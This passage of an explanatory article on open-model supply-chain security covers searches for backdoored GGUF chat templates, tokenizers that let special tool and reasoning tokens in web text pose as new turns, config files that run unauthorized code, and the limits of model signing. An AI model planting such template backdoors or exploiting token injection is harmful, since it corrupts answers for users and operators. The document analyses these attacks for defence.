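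Hodgkinson doesn't explain how the final grouping worked, and the value of the search depends on it. Fogel and colleagues' backdoors added fewer than ten lines to templates that can be hundreds of lines long. If Splunk's program merged nearly identical templates, a reviewer might have read the clean version and never seen the altered one. Merging only exact copies would have avoided this problem, but then it is hard to see how so few templates remained.

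Comparing the page with the file can also miss tampering, because whoever publishes a repository controls both and could put the altered template in each. Comparing each file with the original developer's template would be a stronger test.

### What the null result can rule out

Suppose that $k$ malicious templates existed and that Splunk had the same chance $d$ of noticing each one. The chance of finding none of them is

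$$(1-d)^k.$$

If $d$ is one half, Splunk would have only a 3% chance of missing all of five altered templates. If $d$ is one tenth, it would have a 5% chance of missing all of 28. Nobody has measured $d$. Splunk could have estimated it by adding some altered templates to its data and counting how many the reviewer noticed.

The search is therefore good evidence against widespread, openly worded tampering in the GGUF files that Hugging Face listed in January 2026. It can't rule out a handful of disguised templates, and it doesn't cover later uploads, other download sites or the templates in ordinary Transformers folders.

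A complete review would be feasible because the 1.8 million files share only 3,130 templates. At ten minutes per template, one person could read them all in about 520 hours, or 13 working weeks. Removing exact copies of developers' official templates would leave less to read, and a current language model could do the first pass.

### Ordinary defects in popular tokenizers

Accidental defects are much easier to find. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) surveyed popular tokenizers for a defect that matters for agents, which read web pages, emails and other outside text. If this text contains the characters of a special token, the tokenizer normally converts them into the real token, and the model may then mistake part of a web page for the start of a new turn. Hugging Face's tokenizers have an option that treats such characters as ordinary text.

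The option affects only tokens that the model's files label as special. Many models have other tokens that mark a tool call, a tool's result or a stretch of reasoning, but their files label these as ordinary additions to the vocabulary, so the option doesn't affect them.

Zhan and colleagues took the 400 most downloaded text-generation models on Hugging Face that had a chat template and a tokenizer that loaded without custom code. They encoded the text of every added token with the option on and off, and checked whether it still became a single token. Many of the tokenizers behaved identically, which left 67 distinct configurations. In 33 of these, the option missed between 1 and 19 tool or reasoning tokens, with a median of 4.

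| Model | Tool and reasoning tokens that the option misses |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 13 |
| GLM-4.5 and GLM-4.6 | 10 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 7 |
| Qwen3, several sizes | 6 |
| Kimi K2 Instruct | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B | 0 |
| gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b | 0 |

The 33 affected tokenizer configurations make up 49% of the configurations but account for 255 of the 400 models, or 64%. This is because each affected configuration appears in about eight models on average, while each of the others appears in about four.

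Such copying also happens within one developer's own releases. GLM-4.6 uses the configuration of its predecessor, GLM-4.5, unchanged, so it has the same ten unprotected tokens. Reusing a tokenizer is normally sensible, because the new model can build on the old one's vocabulary and existing software keeps working. But a correction to GLM-4.5's files would not change GLM-4.6's, just as Meta's corrections to Llama 3 did not reach other people's copies.

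The labels may be deliberate. Software usually drops special tokens from a model's output, so labeling the markers around a tool call as ordinary keeps them in the output for the parser. If so, changing the labels would restore the protection but could break tool calls unless a developer also changed the software.

The census counts models for which the option gives incomplete protection. It doesn't measure how many operators use the option, or how often a web page contains one of these tokens. Its sample is also skewed toward popular models, whose files probably get more attention than most.

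### Files that run unauthorized code

An altered template of the kind described above changes the model's answers without running anything unusual. Other malicious files can make the computer run an attacker's program, perhaps before the model has answered any questions. Software can detect these files more easily because harmful programs tend to contain recognizable commands.

Ding, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *A Rusty Link in the AI Supply Chain*, looked for configuration files that could lead to unauthorized code. They collected the names of 150,000 Hugging Face repositories and searched the configuration files for entries that mention web addresses, file locations or other repositories.

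| Possible risk | Repositories flagged |
|---|---|
| reading or writing files | 13,091 |
| contacting a website | 1,324 |
| loading from another repository | 35,761 |

Nearly all of these flags seem to be false alarms. The researchers examined 1,000 of the flagged repositories with ConfigScan, a tool that has a language model read the configuration together with the instructions for running the model. ConfigScan found two suspicious repositories, and a manual check confirmed that the other 998 were harmless. Many of the flags in the last row probably have an innocent cause. The rule compares the model name in the configuration with the repository's name, and a fine-tuned model's configuration often still contains the name of the model it came from.

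If the sample was random and no repository had more than one flag, two in 1,000 would imply about 100 suspicious repositories among the 50,000 or so flagged. With only two cases, the true number could plausibly be from about 12 to 360. The two repositories have almost the same name, so they may come from the same source. Both pointed to unknown repositories. Ding and colleagues call this a potential risk but don't report that either one harmed anyone.

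ConfigScan's results don't measure how often configuration files contain a wrong temperature or a missing stop token. These errors can change a model's answers even when the file passes every check for unauthorized code.

Some models need custom code to load, which Transformers runs only if the user agrees. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) found such code in 36,697 of 2.1 million Hugging Face repositories, or 1.7%. The researchers also ran four security tools, including ModelScan, on the repositories they had collected, and none of the tools warned about the code that runs during loading. These tools mainly inspect the files that store a model's weights, and do little to check configuration files or the rest of the repository.

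*Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) describes a scan of models from Hugging Face that found malicious weight files able to run system commands or give an attacker remote control of the computer. Attackers therefore do use the site. They may prefer files that run code because these give them control of a machine at once, while a template backdoor has no effect until someone types the trigger.

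Until May 2024, llama-cpp-python, a library for using llama.cpp from Python, ran chat templates without restrictions, so a malicious template could execute any program. The developers fixed this by limiting what a template can do. Fogel and colleagues note that the fix has no effect on their template backdoors, which need only the features that every template uses.

### What hashes and signatures prove

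A *hash* is a checksum that is practically impossible to forge. Changing one space in a template completely changes its hash. A *signature* adds the signer's identity. The publisher calculates the hashes of a model's files and signs the list with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. According to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*, a successful check shows that the signature belongs to a known, trusted identity and that the model hasn't changed since signing.

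This would reveal whether someone had altered a developer's template on the way to the user, but not whether the original template was correct. Meta could have signed Llama 3 with its incomplete stop list, and Mistral AI could have signed Mistral Medium 3.5 with its wrong scaling value. Every copy would then have passed the check while producing endless or repetitive answers. The signature on the faulty version would also remain valid after the developer published a corrected one, so a user needs to know which version is current.

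A signature also covers only the files the signer lists. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) reports that developers commonly sign just some of a model's files, such as the weights, and keep editing templates and settings afterward. Signing and checking all the files would have blocked the attack in that paper, but this practice is rare on open sites.

GGUF files are harder to verify because compressing the weights creates a new file that the original developer's signature doesn't cover. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) calls this a verifiability gap. The person who made the GGUF file can sign it, but that signature only identifies who packaged it. An attacker can also sign a poisoned file, and the check will succeed for anyone who trusts the attacker's account.

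### Who signs models

Tools for signing models are recent. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released the first full version of its signing software on April 4, 2025 (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*). The software works with any model format. The group's standard covers a whole model folder, so one signature can cover the template and settings along with the weights.

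NVIDIA is the clearest adopter of model signing. It signs each version of the models it hosts in NGC, its model catalog. OpenSSF also names Google's Kaggle, a site for sharing data and models, but describes the features there as a prototype. The prototype would sign a model automatically during upload, so publishers would not have to learn a new tool.

A signature is useful only if someone checks it. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that as of July 2026, checking signatures when a server downloads a model was still a manual step. Red Hat distributes a tool that can do this automatically before a service starts, but operators have to mark the services they want it to check. Fogel and colleagues report that people redistribute GGUF files without signatures or any record of how the files were made.

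Users of GGUF files can already compare templates with a small program published by Fogel and colleagues. It extracts the template from each of two files, compares their hashes and displays any lines that differ. It ignores the weights, so it works even when the two files use different compression. The program needs a trusted copy for comparison, and it also flags the many harmless edits that packagers make, so an operator has to read the differing lines and decide whether they belong there.
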